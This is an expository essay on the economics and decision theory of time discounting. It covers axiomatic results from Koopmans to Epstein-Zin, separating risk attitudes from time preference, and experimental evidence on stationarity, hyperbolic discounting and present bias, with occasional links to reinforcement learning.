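The best-known alternative to discounting is the overtaking criterion of the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker. Researchers later applied a version of it to policies in reinforcement learning. Under this criterion, one stream is at least as good as another if, from some period on, its running total never falls below the other's. The criterion satisfies both requirements above, but it leaves some streams unranked. For example, (1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, …) has running totals of 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 5, while (0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, …) has 0, 2, 2, 4, 4, 6. The lead changes every period, so neither stays ahead. Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero (2007), in *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams*, proved that no numerical function preserves the criterion's rankings, whatever definition of closeness one chooses.

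Judging streams by their long-run average keeps equal treatment but can ignore improvements. A century of bad years followed by good years forever has the same average as good years throughout. Some streams also have no long-run average. Suppose a good year counts as 1 and a bad year as 0. If one good year is followed by ten bad ones, then a hundred good ones, then a thousand bad ones, and so on, the average keeps swinging between about 0.09 and 0.91.

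*On Multiple Discount Rates*, by Chambers and Echenique, keeps discounting but does not commit to one discount factor. In one of their models, a person prefers one stream to another only if its discounted value is higher for every factor in some set. The can-collecting robot's two plans, with rewards of 2, 0, 3 and 4, 0, 0, are equally good at a factor of about 0.82. If the set runs from 0.85 to 0.95, the first plan is better. If it runs from 0.5 to 0.9, the model does not rank the plans. The model allows for uncertainty about the discount factor, but it does not treat periods equally.

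One can also rank fewer streams. In 1928 the mathematician Frank Ramsey compared plans for a nation's saving without discounting by considering only those that approach "bliss" quickly enough. In bliss, either people want no more goods or extra capital produces nothing more. Koopmans, in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, adapted this to a growing population by replacing bliss with the path that keeps consumption per person at the highest sustainable level. He argued that the excluded plans are clearly worse.

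His solution works only if the planner adds up utility per person. If the planner instead weights each generation by its size, so that every individual counts equally, there is no best plan when the population grows forever. Delaying the rewards of an early sacrifice a little longer always increases the total. Koopmans concluded that an endless future sets "mathematical limits on the autonomy of ethical thought".

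### Whether the mathematics answers Ramsey

Ramsey thought that discounting other people's enjoyment because it comes later was "ethically indefensible" and came from "the weakness of the imagination". Chichilnisky and colleagues note that at a discount rate of 2 percent a year, a life that starts 35 years from now counts about half as much as an identical life that starts today.

The economist Kenneth Arrow considered Koopmans's work a "crushing answer" to Ramsey's position. On this view, ranking endless futures requires impatience, and accepting impatience does not imply that later people matter less. In Arrow's example, the first generation can invest its income, and each unit invested yields a small return every year forever. Without discounting, the endless returns outweigh any sacrifice, so any investment short of the entire income could be improved by investing more. Arrow also found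 it morally unacceptable to demand such sacrifices of any generation.

The mathematical reply seems weaker than Arrow believed. A discount factor of 0.999999 satisfies Koopmans's axioms just as 0.98 does, so the theorems cannot justify a rate of 2 percent. Chichilnisky and colleagues also argue that Koopmans had a single consumer in mind, and they report that Diamond himself opposed using these results to settle how to treat future generations.

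Another participant in the *Study week* pointed out that such results depend heavily on where time begins. If time has no beginning or end, a positive discount rate fails too, because the weights on past years grow without limit. Zero is then the only rate that works in an unchanging economy. He considered it a fallacy to conclude from these results that people have no choice about how patient to be.

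Chichilnisky and colleagues prefer to drop the assumption that humanity will certainly last forever. If the chance of extinction is 1 in 1,000 each year, people 500 years from now have about a 61 percent chance of existing. A planner who gives equal weight to everyone who will actually live, and maximizes expected total utility, gives each year's welfare 0.999 times the weight of the year before. The result is a discounted sum whose discount factor is the annual probability of survival. For the total to be finite, the expected number of people who ever live must be finite and each person's utility must be bounded. This answers Ramsey better than the impossibility theorems do, because it gives a reason for the size of the discount. *Once Upon a Time Preference* (Traeger, 2012) goes further. With a finite horizon and a more general attitude to risk, its rationality axioms rule out any additional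 discounting for the passage of time alone.

### What choices between dated payments reveal

In 1982 Peter Fishburn and Ariel Rubinstein showed that a person's discount factor cannot be inferred from choices between single payments at different dates, such as $100 now or $110 in a year, however many of them she makes.

Their theorem concerns single payments, written (x, t) for an amount x at time t. Manzini and Mariotti (2007), in *Choice Over Time*, list the axioms for payments of zero or more:

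- Order: preferences are complete and transitive.
- Monotonicity: at any given time, more money is better.
- Continuity: small changes in amounts or dates do not cause jumps in preference.
- Impatience: a positive amount is better sooner, and the timing of a zero payment does not matter.
- Stationarity: if two payments are equally good, they remain so when both move by the same length of time.

Impatience is an axiom here because there are no endless streams from which to derive it. The theorem states that for any γ between 0 and 1, some continuous, increasing function u represents these preferences, so that (x, t) is at least as good as (y, s) exactly when

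γᵗu(x) ≥ γˢu(y)

The discount factor is arbitrary because a change in u can compensate for a change in γ. Suppose someone's preferences fit γ = 0.9 and u(x) = x. Then $100 now is worth 100 and $110 in a year is worth 99, so she takes the $100. Squaring every value gives γ = 0.81 and u(x) = x². The two payments are then worth 10,000 and 9,801, and squaring preserves every other comparison between single payments. In general, raising u to the power ln β / ln α compensates for changing the discount factor from α to β (Benoît and Ok, 2005, *Delay Aversion*).

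Streams of payments remove this freedom, because the values have to be added. For example, under the first pair of γ and u, $60 now and another $60 in a year is worth more than $100 now (114 to 100), but under the second pair it is worth less (6,516 to 10,000). We can therefore infer someone's discount factor from her choices between streams.

Even then, the discount factor alone does not show how strongly a person favors the present. Benoît and Ok compare two people who each divide a fixed sum over time. One has u(x) = x and the higher discount factor, and the other has u(x) = √x. The first spends everything at once, since waiting only reduces the value of each dollar. The second spreads the money out, because the first few dollars in any period are worth the most to her. If she has $100 and a discount factor of 0.5, she spends $75 in the first period and $18.75 in the second.

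Fishburn and Rubinstein had doubts about their own last axiom, stationarity. Manzini and Mariotti quote them as saying they knew of "no persuasive argument for stationarity" as a psychological assumption. Fishburn and Rubinstein also proved a theorem that replaces stationarity with a weaker condition, which requires that if (x, t) is as good as (y, s), and (y, r) is as good as (z, t), then (x, r) is as good as (z, s). The value of receiving payment x at time t is then φ(t)u(x), where φ decreases with time but not necessarily at a constant rate.

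## 1965 to 1989: what changes when the future is uncertain

Koopmans's theorems are about streams that the person knows in advance, but most real choices are between lotteries over streams. Someone can accept both Koopmans's axioms and the vNM axioms and still reject the obvious way to extend the theory to lotteries, which is to add up the discounted utilities within each stream, as Koopmans's axioms allow, and then average these sums over the possible streams, as the vNM axioms allow. Economists call the result discounted expected utility, and in reinforcement learning it is the expected return.

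Suppose a person ranks sure streams by a sum S and also obeys the vNM axioms. Her utility function must rank sure streams in the same order as S, so it could be any increasing function of S, such as S itself, √S or S². These functions all rank sure streams the same way but can rank gambles differently. Adding over time and averaging over chance are therefore separate assumptions, and connecting them requires a further axiom.

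### Additive independence

Peter Fishburn supplied the axiom, additive independence, in his 1965 paper *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets*. It requires a person to be indifferent between two lotteries whenever each period's outcomes have the same probabilities in both, even if the lotteries combine outcomes across periods differently.

Two lotteries over a pair of years make a simple test:

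- Lottery 1 gives (10, 0) or (0, 10) at even odds.
- Lottery 2 gives (10, 10) or (0, 0) at even odds.

Lotteries 1 and 2 both offer an even chance of 10 in the first year and an even chance of 10 in the second. A discounted sum gives each an expected utility of ½(1 + γ)(u(10) + u(0)), so anyone who maximizes a discounted sum is indifferent between them, whatever her u and γ. Someone who maximizes the expected square root of the total prefers lottery 1. It always totals 10, which has a square root of about 3.16, while lottery 2 totals 20 or 0 with equal probability, which gives an expected square root of about 2.24. Yet she ranks streams that involve no uncertainty exactly as an undiscounted sum does.

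It is easy to see why the axiom produces a sum. With two periods, choose a reference outcome for each, a₀ and b₀. An even chance of (a, b) or (a₀, b₀) gives each period the same odds as an even chance of (a, b₀) or (a₀, b). Indifference between these lotteries means that

U(a, b) + U(a₀, b₀) = U(a, b₀) + U(a₀, b)

and therefore

U(a, b) = U(a, b₀) + [U(a₀, b) − U(a₀, b₀)]

The first term depends only on a, and the bracket depends only on b. Debreu's theorem about sure streams needed at least three periods, but Fishburn's theorem needs only two. Fishburn's theorem also doesn't require continuity or any particular kind of outcome.

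Scott Richard described the preference for lottery 1 in *Multivariate Risk Aversion, Utility Independence and Separable Utility Functions* (1975). Economists now usually call it correlation aversion, because in lottery 2 a good first year always comes with a good second year. The person who prefers lottery 1 accepts uneven years in exchange for a guaranteed total. Kochov explains in *Stationary Cardinal Utility* (2015) that her dislike of risk and her dislike of unevenness over time cancel exactly in the standard model, because the curvature of u determines both.

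Whether indifference is reasonable seems to depend on the case. An office that wants cans collected has little reason to care whether the robot's good days come together, but the timing matters more for a household's income. Van den Heuvel (2008), in *Temporal Risk Aversion and Asset Prices*, finds it plausible that a consumer would dislike lasting shocks to consumption more than unrelated ups and downs, and calls indifference to how risk is spread over time a strong assumption. Experimenters have since measured correlation aversion directly.

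People can also prefer good outcomes to be correlated. *Graphical models for preference and utility* (Bacchus and Grove, 2013) gives the example of someone who assigns utility 5 to being healthy and wealthy, 2 to being only healthy, 1 to being only wealthy and 0 to being neither. If all four combinations are equally likely, her expected utility is 2. If she has an even chance of both or neither, it rises to 2.5, even though her chance of being healthy and her chance of being wealthy are each still one half.

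### Utility independence and the multiplicative form

Ralph Keeney introduced a weaker condition in his 1971 paper *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences*. A group of periods is utility independent of the others if a person's ranking of lotteries over that group does not depend on the fixed outcomes in the other periods. This condition applies separability to lotteries and is stricter than separability for sure outcomes.

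Suppose a person's utility is the square root of her total payment over two years. If the first year pays nothing, she prefers a sure 4 in the second year to an even chance of 10 or 0, because the sure amount has a utility of 2 and the gamble has an expected utility of 1.58. If the first year pays 100, she prefers the gamble, at 10.24 against 10.20. The first year's payment changes her willingness to take risks in the second year, even though it never changes her ranking of sure amounts.

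Suppose instead that each of two years is utility independent of the other. Let X be the utility of the first year's outcome when the second year has its reference outcome, and let Y be the same for the second year, with both references worth 0. For any fixed second year, the person ranks lotteries over the first year in the same way. Since vNM utilities are unique except for zero point and unit, her utility must be Y + gX, where g depends only on the second year. By the same argument it must also be X + GY, where G depends only on the first. These expressions are equal only if (g − 1)/Y = (G − 1)/X. The left side depends on one year and the right side on the other, so both equal some constant k, and

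U = X + Y + kXY

If k is 0, this is a sum. Otherwise it can be rewritten as a product, 1 + kU = (1 + kX)(1 + kY). The utilities for health and wealth fit this form with X = 2, Y = 1 and k = 1. In the test with the two lotteries, let a payment of 10 have utility 1 in either year and let k = −0.5. Then (10, 10) has utility 1.5, so lottery 2 has expected utility 0.75 and lottery 1 has expected utility 1. A negative k produces correlation aversion, which Richard showed the additive form never does.

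The result extends to any number of periods. According to a theorem in Keeney and Howard Raiffa's textbook on decisions with several objectives, which Bacchus and Grove restate, utility is either a sum or a product of one-period functions, up to a constant, if every group of periods is utility independent of the rest. If only each single period is independent of the others, the formula may need a separate constant for every group of periods that interact. Keeney's 1974 paper *Multiplicative Utility Functions* made the conditions easier to check. It uses as many assumptions as there are attributes (here, periods), and each assumption concerns either a trade-off between two attributes or lotteries over one.

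In *Generalized Utility Independence and Some Implications* (1975), Fishburn and Keeney gave an argument for addition. If utility has neither an upper nor a lower limit, the multiplicative form reverses some preferences. In the two-year formula, an extreme enough X makes 1 + kX negative, so a better second year lowers total utility. Someone who accepts utility independence, has unlimited utility in both directions and never reverses her preferences must therefore use a sum. The argument doesn't apply to people whose utility has an upper or lower limit.

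### Expected utility with stationarity

Utility independence allows every period to have its own function. Stationarity connects the periods, as it did for sure streams, but it has much stronger consequences for lotteries. Suppose that giving two lotteries over streams the same sure first outcome, and moving everything else one period later, never changes which one the person prefers. Suppose also that she obeys the vNM axioms. Then

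U(c, rest) = u(c) + b(c) × U(rest)

where b(c) is positive. The discount factor may depend on the outcome, but the rest must enter linearly.

The proof holds the first outcome c fixed and considers lotteries over what follows. The person ranks these lotteries by the expected value of U(c, rest) and, by stationarity, also by the expected value of U(rest). Two utility functions that rank all lotteries identically can differ only in zero point and unit, so U(c, rest) = u(c) + b(c)U(rest), where b(c) is positive. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) uses the same argument.

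Richard Meyer derived this recursion in *Preferences over Time*, a 1976 chapter of Keeney and Raiffa's book (reprinted 1993). Larry Epstein derived it without relying on a sum in *Stationary cardinal utility and optimal growth under uncertainty* (1983). The recursion has the same form as the earlier example of careful and reckless years.

When outcomes are certain, Koopmans's postulates allow almost any rule for combining the first outcome with the rest of the stream. Most of these rules violate stationarity once there are lotteries. Suppose a person values a stream at c + √(value of the rest), where c is the value of the first year's outcome, and she must choose between a sure continuation worth 12 and an even chance of continuations worth 1 or 25. If the continuation starts now, she prefers the gamble, because its average value is 13. If both options follow the same first year, she takes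 the square root before averaging, so the gamble adds 3 to the value of the stream and the sure continuation adds 3.46. The year's delay has reversed her choice. Kochov points out that many later economic models use rules of this kind, and that they stop being stationary when economists combine them with expected utility.

If additive independence holds between the first period and everything after it, b must be constant, because u(c) + b(c) × U(rest) is a sum of a function of c and a function of the rest only if b is the same for every c. The vNM axioms, stationarity for lotteries and additive independence together therefore yield the standard discounted expected utility formula. Without additive independence, utility can still be calculated step by step, but the discount factor may vary with c.

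Meyer and Epstein also concluded that b(c) can never exceed 1. If it did, repeatedly putting c in front of two streams with unequal utilities would multiply the difference by b(c) each time, so the difference would grow without limit. They assumed for this argument that utility is bounded and that the person has preferences over all possible streams. Pitis, who brought the recursion into reinforcement learning, rejects the second assumption, arguing that a chess program doesn't need to evaluate a game in which the same pawn makes the same opening move forever.

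### Exponential utility of a total

One important objective that looks quite different turns out to obey this recursion. Let R be the undiscounted total of the rewards in a finite stream, and let

U = (1 − exp(−kR))/k

with k above 0. Each extra unit of reward adds less than the one before, and U never exceeds 1/k. As k approaches 0, U approaches R.

Split the total into the first reward r and the remaining total R′, so that exp(−kR) = exp(−kr) × exp(−kR′). If U′ is the utility of the rest, then exp(−kR′) = 1 − kU′. Substituting gives

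U = (1 − exp(−kr))/k + exp(−kr) × U′

This is the recursion with u(r) = (1 − exp(−kr))/k and b(r) = exp(−kr). A larger reward now lowers the discount factor on everything later. With k = 0.1, lottery 1 is worth 6.32 and lottery 2 is worth 4.32, so this person is correlation averse. Unlike the person who maximizes the square root of the total, she does not take more risks after a good first year, because a first reward shared by both options rescales the difference in value between their continuations but doesn't change which one she prefers. A negative reward gives a discount factor above 1, which is possible because utility has no lower limit if losses can be arbitrarily large. The formula is little use for endless streams, because every stream with a reward of at least 1 each year is worth 1/k.

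Ordinary discounting does not fit into this objective. Suppose a person applies exponential utility, again with k = 0.1, to a discounted total with γ = 0.5. She prefers a sure 7 today to an even chance of 20 or 0, with an expected utility of 5.03 against 4.32. If both options arrive a year later, discounting shrinks the 7 to 3.5 and the 20 to 10 before she applies the exponential, and she prefers the gamble, 3.16 against 2.95. The delay makes her less averse to the same risk, which violates stationarity for lotteries.

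This conflict underlies Traeger's result about discounting. He considers a person who adds up utilities over sure streams and dislikes risk more than her dislike of uneven consumption can explain. If her attitude to lotteries is stationary and she doesn't care when she learns the outcome, her discount factor must be 1. Engineers had already met these alternatives in control theory. D. H. Jacobson used the undiscounted exponential objective in 1973. Later researchers added discounting and found that their control rules changed strangely with time. In 1995 Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent restored stationarity by dropping the assumption that people don't care when they learn the outcome.

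### When the uncertainty resolves

That indifference follows from the definition of a lottery over streams. Suppose a person consumes 1 this year and 5 next year, and a coin toss decides whether she gets 10 or 0 the year after. The coin could be tossed next year or the year after. Either way, she faces (1, 5, 10) or (1, 5, 0) at even odds, so anyone who ranks lotteries by the expected value of a single utility function over streams doesn't care when the coin is tossed.

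Kreps and Porteus (1978), in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory*, studied people who do care. Their objects of choice are temporal lotteries, which are trees that record when each piece of uncertainty resolves. The person obeys the vNM axioms for uncertainty that resolves at one date, but she need not treat an early toss and a late one alike. One form of the resulting value, which Stanca (2023) uses in *Recursive Preferences, Correlation Aversion, and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, is

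V = u(c) + γφ⁻¹(E[φ(V′)])

Here V′ is the value from the next period onwards, E is the average over what may have happened by then, and φ is an increasing function that represents her attitude to risk. The term φ⁻¹(E[φ(V′)]) is the sure value she finds as good as the gamble. If φ is a straight line, the formula is discounted expected utility.

Let u(c) = c, γ = 1 and φ(x) = √x. With the late toss, the gamble between 10 and 0 is worth a sure 2.5 to her, because (½√10)² = 2.5, so the whole tree is worth 1 + 5 + 2.5 = 8.5. With the early toss, next year's value is either 15 or 5, which is worth a sure 9.33 to her, so the tree is worth 10.33. The square root curves less at higher values, so the risk bothers her less when she evaluates it together with the 5.

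She would even choose the early toss over a late one that guaranteed her consumption of 2 this year instead of 1. The late toss would offer the same prospects after this year, but it is worth only 9.5. She would therefore give up consumption this year to learn the result early, even though she cannot use the information.

Traeger argues that a rational person would not pay for such news. A defender can reply that hardly any news is useless in practice. *Timing of resolution of uncertainty* (*Theoretical Economics*, 2015) gives one version of this reply, pointing out that an apparent taste for early news may come from actions the modeler does not observe. For example, a person may want to buy durable goods that suit her future income, or prepare herself mentally. Kreps and Porteus had suggested a similar interpretation in 1979. This explains why people might behave as the formula predicts,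 but it also means that a model that fully described their options would not need a special taste for early news.

### Separating risk from time

Economists became interested in these preferences mainly because the standard formula uses the same u for attitudes to risk and for attitudes to shifting consumption between years. Chew and Epstein (1990) mention a conjecture that this inflexibility explains why the standard models had fit the data badly. Making b depend on the outcome doesn't help much. Kochov proves that for endless futures, a person's choices between sure streams determine b completely and U except for its zero point and unit, so those choices also determine her attitude to risk.

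Epstein and Zin (1989), in *Substitution, Risk Aversion, and the Temporal Behavior of Consumption and Asset Returns*, separated the two. In a common version of their model, the value of a future, measured in units of consumption, is

W = (c^ρ + γ(E[W′^α])^(ρ/α))^(1/ρ)

A lower ρ means a stronger preference for even consumption over time, and a lower α means more aversion to risk. When α = ρ, the formula gives the same rankings as discounted expected utility.

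Two people with ρ = 0.5 and the same γ rank all sure streams identically. Suppose next year is the last, and each person has an even chance of consuming 100 or 25. If the first person has α = 0.5 and the second has α = −1, the first values the gamble the same as a sure 56.25 and the second values it the same as a sure 40. Discounted expected utility cannot describe them both, because under it two people who rank sure streams identically must also agree about the gamble.

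Like Kreps and Porteus, Epstein and Zin give up the axiom of indifference to when risk resolves. Duffie and Epstein (1992) considered this axiom reasonable to give up. As a result, the separation of risk from time is incomplete, because changing α while holding ρ fixed also changes how much the person would pay for early news. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2019) state in *Time Consistency, Temporal Resolution Indifference and the Separation of Time and Risk* that no existing model always combines consistent plans, indifference to the timing of news and a full separation of risk from time. They identify conditions under which an older model has all three properties in saving and investment problems.

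A preference for early news can also work against correlation aversion. Stanca compares one coin toss that settles consumption in every later period with a separate toss for each period. The single toss gives all the news at once, but separate tosses let good and bad years offset each other. Suppose the person with φ(x) = √x and γ = 1 faces two later years that each pay 10 or 0. A single toss in the first of these years is as good to her as a sure total of 5, and separate tosses are as good as 6.55, so she prefers separate tosses despite the later news. Stanca proves that people who prefer early news at every discount factor always choose separate tosses if and only if φ's relative risk aversion never falls as values rise. Epstein and Zin's preferences meet this condition.

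### Uncertainty without given probabilities

All these results take the probabilities as given. Kochov drops this assumption but keeps a version of stationarity in which consumption is delayed but the news about it is not. The discount factor can still depend on the current outcome, but on nothing else, and the person must treat uncertainty almost as if she considered several probability distributions and judged each option by the one that is worst for it. Most of Epstein and Zin's preferences violate this version of stationarity.

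Bastianello and Faro instead restore discounted expected utility with a strong form of stationarity, in which the income inserted into both streams may be uncertain. In their example, a firm chooses between solar and carbon technology before an election. Solar earns a subsidy of 10 if the Democrats win, and carbon earns 10 if the Republicans win. The manager considers both results equally likely and is indifferent between the technologies. Then the Republicans postpone the subsidies by a year and promise every firm a tax cut worth 7 in the meantime if they win. Strong stationarity requires the manager to stay indifferent. But solar now pays something whoever wins, while carbon pays 17 or nothing, so a cautious manager might well prefer solar. Bastianello and Faro therefore also study a weaker axiom, which applies only when the inserted income rises and falls with all the later income in both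 streams, so that it cannot hedge either stream.

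## 1981 to 2026: experiments on stationarity, in individuals and in groups

Koopmans's theorem and the later results on lotteries assume stationarity, which is fairly easy to test. An experimenter offers someone a smaller payment soon or a larger one later, then delays both by the same amount and checks whether the person's choice changes. Many people switch, and no fixed discount factor fits their choices, though they may still add up the values of separate periods.

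### Falling discount rates

In 1981 the economist Richard Thaler asked people how much money they would want in a month, a year or ten years instead of $15 now. Frederick and colleagues report median answers of $20, $50 and $100. If every dollar is worth the same, these answers imply continuously compounded discount rates of 345, 120 and 19 percent a year. Collins's *Exponential discounting anomalies* gives medians from another version of the questions: $30 in three months, $60 in a year and $100 in three years. For those answers, the annual rate falls from 277 to 63 percent.

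Economists call this pattern hyperbolic discounting, because a hyperbola fits such answers better than an exponential curve does. Richard Herrnstein and James Mazur proposed that a payment t days away is worth the fraction

D(t) = 1/(1 + αt)

of an immediate one, where a larger α means a steeper fall. George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec generalized the formula to (1 + αt)^(−k/α), which becomes the ordinary exponential e^(−kt) as α approaches 0.

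In 1997 David Laibson used a simpler version, quasi-hyperbolic discounting, to study saving. Its weights on successive periods are

1, βγ, βγ², βγ³, …

with β below 1. Anything that is not immediate loses the same fraction of its value once, and discounting is constant from then on. The extra weight on the present is called present bias.

Suppose a quasi-hyperbolic discounter with β = 0.8 chooses between $100 today and $110 tomorrow, and γ is close enough to 1 over a single day to ignore. The $110 is worth 88 to her, so she takes the $100. If both payments are delayed by 30 days, they are worth 80 and 88, and she prefers to wait for the $110. A hyperbolic discounter with α = 0.2 makes the same two choices, valuing the payments at 100 and 91.7 without the delay and at 14.3 and 15.3 with it. The hyperbolic discounter switches once the earlier payment is more than five days away, while the quasi-hyperbolic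 discounter switches as soon as neither payment is immediate. Experimenters have observed such reversals in people and in pigeons.

Thaler's answers are weaker evidence against stationarity than they look, because Fishburn and Rubinstein's theorem implies that a suitable u can make them fit a constant discount factor. With γ = 0.9 a year, the values u($15) = 1, u($20) = 1.01, u($50) = 1.11 and u($100) = 2.87 are enough. This function is strange because it barely rises between $15 and $50 and then more than doubles by $100, but no axiom rules it out. A suitable u can also explain Thaler's finding that people discount small sums more steeply than large ones. His respondents wanted $60 in a year instead of $15 now, but only $4,000 in a year instead of $3,000 now. A strict test of stationarity has to offer the same two amounts at two different delays, as the $100 and $110 example does.

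The decline in discount rates is also less general than the formulas imply. Frederick and colleagues plotted the discount factors from many studies against the length of the delay. The factors rose with the delay, as hyperbolic discounting predicts. But when the researchers left out studies with horizons of a year or less, the correlation between discount factor and delay was almost exactly zero.

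Daniel Read offered a different explanation in 2001. He measured discounting over 24 months and over each of the three eight-month intervals within it. The discount rate was about the same in all three intervals, rather than declining with time, but the three together produced more discounting than the 24 months taken whole. Read called this subadditive discounting. Suppose a person values each dollar equally and multiplies by 0.8 for any eight-month delay but by 0.6 for a 24-month delay. She finds $100 in 24 months as good as $60 now. But she also finds it as good as $80 in 16 months, which is as good as $64 in eight months, which is as good as $51.20 now. Her preferences are therefore intransitive, and no discount function that values each payment from today can describe them. *Foundations and Properties of Time Discount Functions* (al-Nowaihi and Dhami, 2014) shows how a function of both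 the starting date and the ending date can produce the usual reversals through declining impatience, subadditivity or both.

A few results conflict with both constant and hyperbolic discounting. In 2000 Ariel Rubinstein offered students either four payments of $997, in March, June, September and November, or four of $1,000, each a month later. Only 34 percent chose the earlier set. Two weeks later he offered them just the choice between $997 in November and $1,000 in December, and 54 percent chose the $997. Under constant discounting, anyone who takes the $997 in November should also prefer the earlier payment in the other three pairs. Hyperbolic discounting predicts an even stronger preference for the earlier payment in those pairs, because they are closer to the present. Rubinstein suspected that listing four dates drew attention away from the delays and towards the amounts.

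### Stationarity, time invariance and dynamic consistency

All these questions compare choices that people make on a single day. Someone who now prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days might still prefer it when the 30 days are over. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separates three properties:

- Stationarity: delaying both payments equally does not change today's preference.
- Time invariance: a preference depends on how far away the payments are, and not on the date when the person is asked.
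- Dynamic consistency (Halevy's "time consistency"): a preference between payments on two particular dates stays the same as those dates approach.

Any two of these imply the third. Suppose a person is indifferent today between $100 now and $104 in a week. If her preferences are time invariant, then in four weeks she will be indifferent between $100 then and $104 a week later. If they are also dynamically consistent, she is already indifferent between those two later payments today. So delaying both payments by four weeks does not change her present ranking, which is stationarity. The other two proofs work the same way.

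Economists have often taken time invariance for granted. In the 1950s Robert Strotz argued that any discount function other than the exponential leads to inconsistent plans, but this holds only under time invariance, when the person applies the same function afresh each day. A tenant whose rent is due on the first of the month might prefer $100 on the first to $110 on the eighth, but $110 on the fifteenth to $100 on the eighth. Her preferences violate stationarity, but she would make the same choices a month ahead as on the day itself, because she cares about the calendar date. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz uses an example about having wine on a particular day to argue that dynamic consistency has some intuitive appeal and stationarity has none.

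Stationary preferences can also be inconsistent over time. A person whose discount factor is 0.9 this year plans to turn down 10 next year in favor of 13 the year after, because the two are worth 9 and 10.53 to her now. If her discount factor has dropped to 0.5 by next year, she takes the 10, since the 13 is then worth only 6.5. At any given time she discounts all future years at the same rate, so an experiment on a single day would not detect the inconsistency.

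Halevy therefore followed the same people over time. His participants were first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia, whom he could pay in their regular weekly classes. This made later payments easy to collect and easier to trust. The students filled in lists of choices between $100 and an amount from $99 to $110 a week later, and similar lists with amounts a tenth as large. In one list the earlier payment was immediate, and in another it was four weeks away. Four weeks later the students chose again between an immediate payment and one in a week. They knew that a coin toss would decide whether the old choice or the new one counted, but they could not see their old answers.

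The amount at which a student switched to the later payment shows how much she wanted for waiting a week. Equal amounts in the two early lists indicate stationarity. Equal amounts in the first list and the last one indicate time invariance, and equal amounts for the same pair of dates indicate dynamic consistency. Halevy analyzed 117 students in this experiment and 59 in a second one, which had a five-week gap and did not reveal in advance that the students would choose again. For the $100 lists, they divide as follows:

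| Stationary | Time invariant | Dynamically consistent | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 41 | 22 |
| Yes | No | No | 25 | 12 |
| No | Yes | No | 12 | 6 |
| No | No | Yes | 15 | 3 |
| No | No | No | 24 | 16 |

Almost half the students in the first experiment were dynamically consistent, and about a quarter of those were not stationary. Of the 61 who were inconsistent, 25 had stationary preferences that changed between the two dates. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting predicts preferences that are time invariant and favor the present, but only 3 of the 117 students in the first experiment and 5 of the 59 in the second had such preferences. Requiring exactly equal amounts is strict, because a student who is nearly indifferent could easily switch one line earlier or later. If we ignore differences of one line, about 60 percent of the first group and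 56 percent of the second count as consistent, but the number who fit quasi-hyperbolic discounting does not rise.

Some of the changes probably come from circumstances. In the first experiment, 25 students took the immediate $100 on every line of one of the lists, and only four of them had time-invariant preferences. Halevy suggests that some of the others were short of cash that day. Students who were non-stationary but consistent might have doubted at first that the later money would arrive, or expected to miss more classes towards the end of term. Such reasons don't require any special attachment to the present.

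Cash is an awkward reward for these tests because a student with savings can take the later payment and still go out to dinner tonight. In *Working over Time* (2015), Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger tested decisions about work as well as money. Halevy summarizes their result as showing that participants were inconsistent about effort but consistent about money. He doubts the comparison because participants made their early decisions about effort in a laboratory and their later ones online. A follow-up corrected another weakness by making the early and late decisions equally likely to count, but the difference was then significant only at high interest rates. The case for present bias over effort seems plausible but less settled than the contrast with money suggests.

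People who restrict their own future choices provide another kind of evidence. Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch let executive-education students at MIT set their own deadlines for three short papers, with a penalty of 1 percent for each day late. The students could have made all three due at the end of term without penalty, yet many chose earlier deadlines. That makes sense for someone who expects that she will later put off work she now wants done. But people who don't foresee this problem won't set early deadlines to prevent it. In an example from Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin, a person never spends half an hour tidying her garage shelves because she always plans to spend a whole day soon cleaning the entire garage.

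### Preferences or errors

Frederick and colleagues hold that people who depart from the standard model mostly do not regard their choices as mistakes, and that the choices probably are not mistakes. They cite an experiment in which people's discount rates for $10 and $1,000 differed more when they answered questions about the two amounts in close succession than when they answered them separately. If people thought the rates ought to match, they would presumably have given more similar rates when answering the questions in close succession.

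Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024), in *Complexity and Time*, tested the opposite view by removing time from the question. They asked participants to value a payment such as $50 after it had "shrunk" 12 times, by 4 percent each time. The payment was immediate, so patience did not matter, and the right answer was $30.64. Participants undervalued payments that shrank a few times and overvalued payments that shrank many times. If each reduction were interpreted as a month of delay, these answers would look like hyperbolic discounting.

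Each of the 500 participants answered both the shrinking questions and matching questions about real delays. The implied annual discount fell by 5.6 percentage points with each additional year in the delay questions, and by 4.8 points, or 86 percent as much, with every 12 additional steps in the shrinking questions. People who gave a high value in one version tended to give a high value in the other, with a correlation of 0.34. Fitting the quasi-hyperbolic formula to the shrinking questions gives β = 0.85, which a researcher would normally read as clear present bias.

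In another experiment, 645 people reported how sure they were of their valuations and answered some questions twice. When they were fully sure and gave the same answer both times, impatience declined a tenth as much as in the other choices. Enke and colleagues conclude from this that errors cause at least 90 percent of the decline. That figure seems too precise, because the people who are sure of their answers may also have different preferences. A separate treatment is less open to this objection. The hyperbolic pattern became stronger when the experimenters wrote amounts or dates as arithmetic problems, such as (4 × 8/2) + (8 × 9/2) − 12 for 40, and gave people 25 seconds to answer.

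The errors do not explain every violation. Enke and colleagues also ran the strict test, in which both payments move by the same four to six months. This lowered the implied annual discount by 4.2 percentage points in the main delay treatment, by 3.1 in another and by 4.1 in a third that used real food-delivery vouchers. In the shrinking questions, the matching change raised it by 3.8 points. The effect was no larger among people who were unsure of their answers or those who faced the arithmetic problems. So these data show some real present bias, but much less than the shape of the discount curve suggests.

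Small violations of stationarity cause only limited error in the standard formula. For single dated payments, *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* (2025) proves a theorem that relates the size of the violation to how close an exponential discount function comes to the person's own, measured by the logarithm of their ratio. For example, someone who gives weight 0.95γᵗ to every future date is never more than about 5 percent away from γᵗ. By this measure, a true hyperbola eventually gets arbitrarily far from any exponential.

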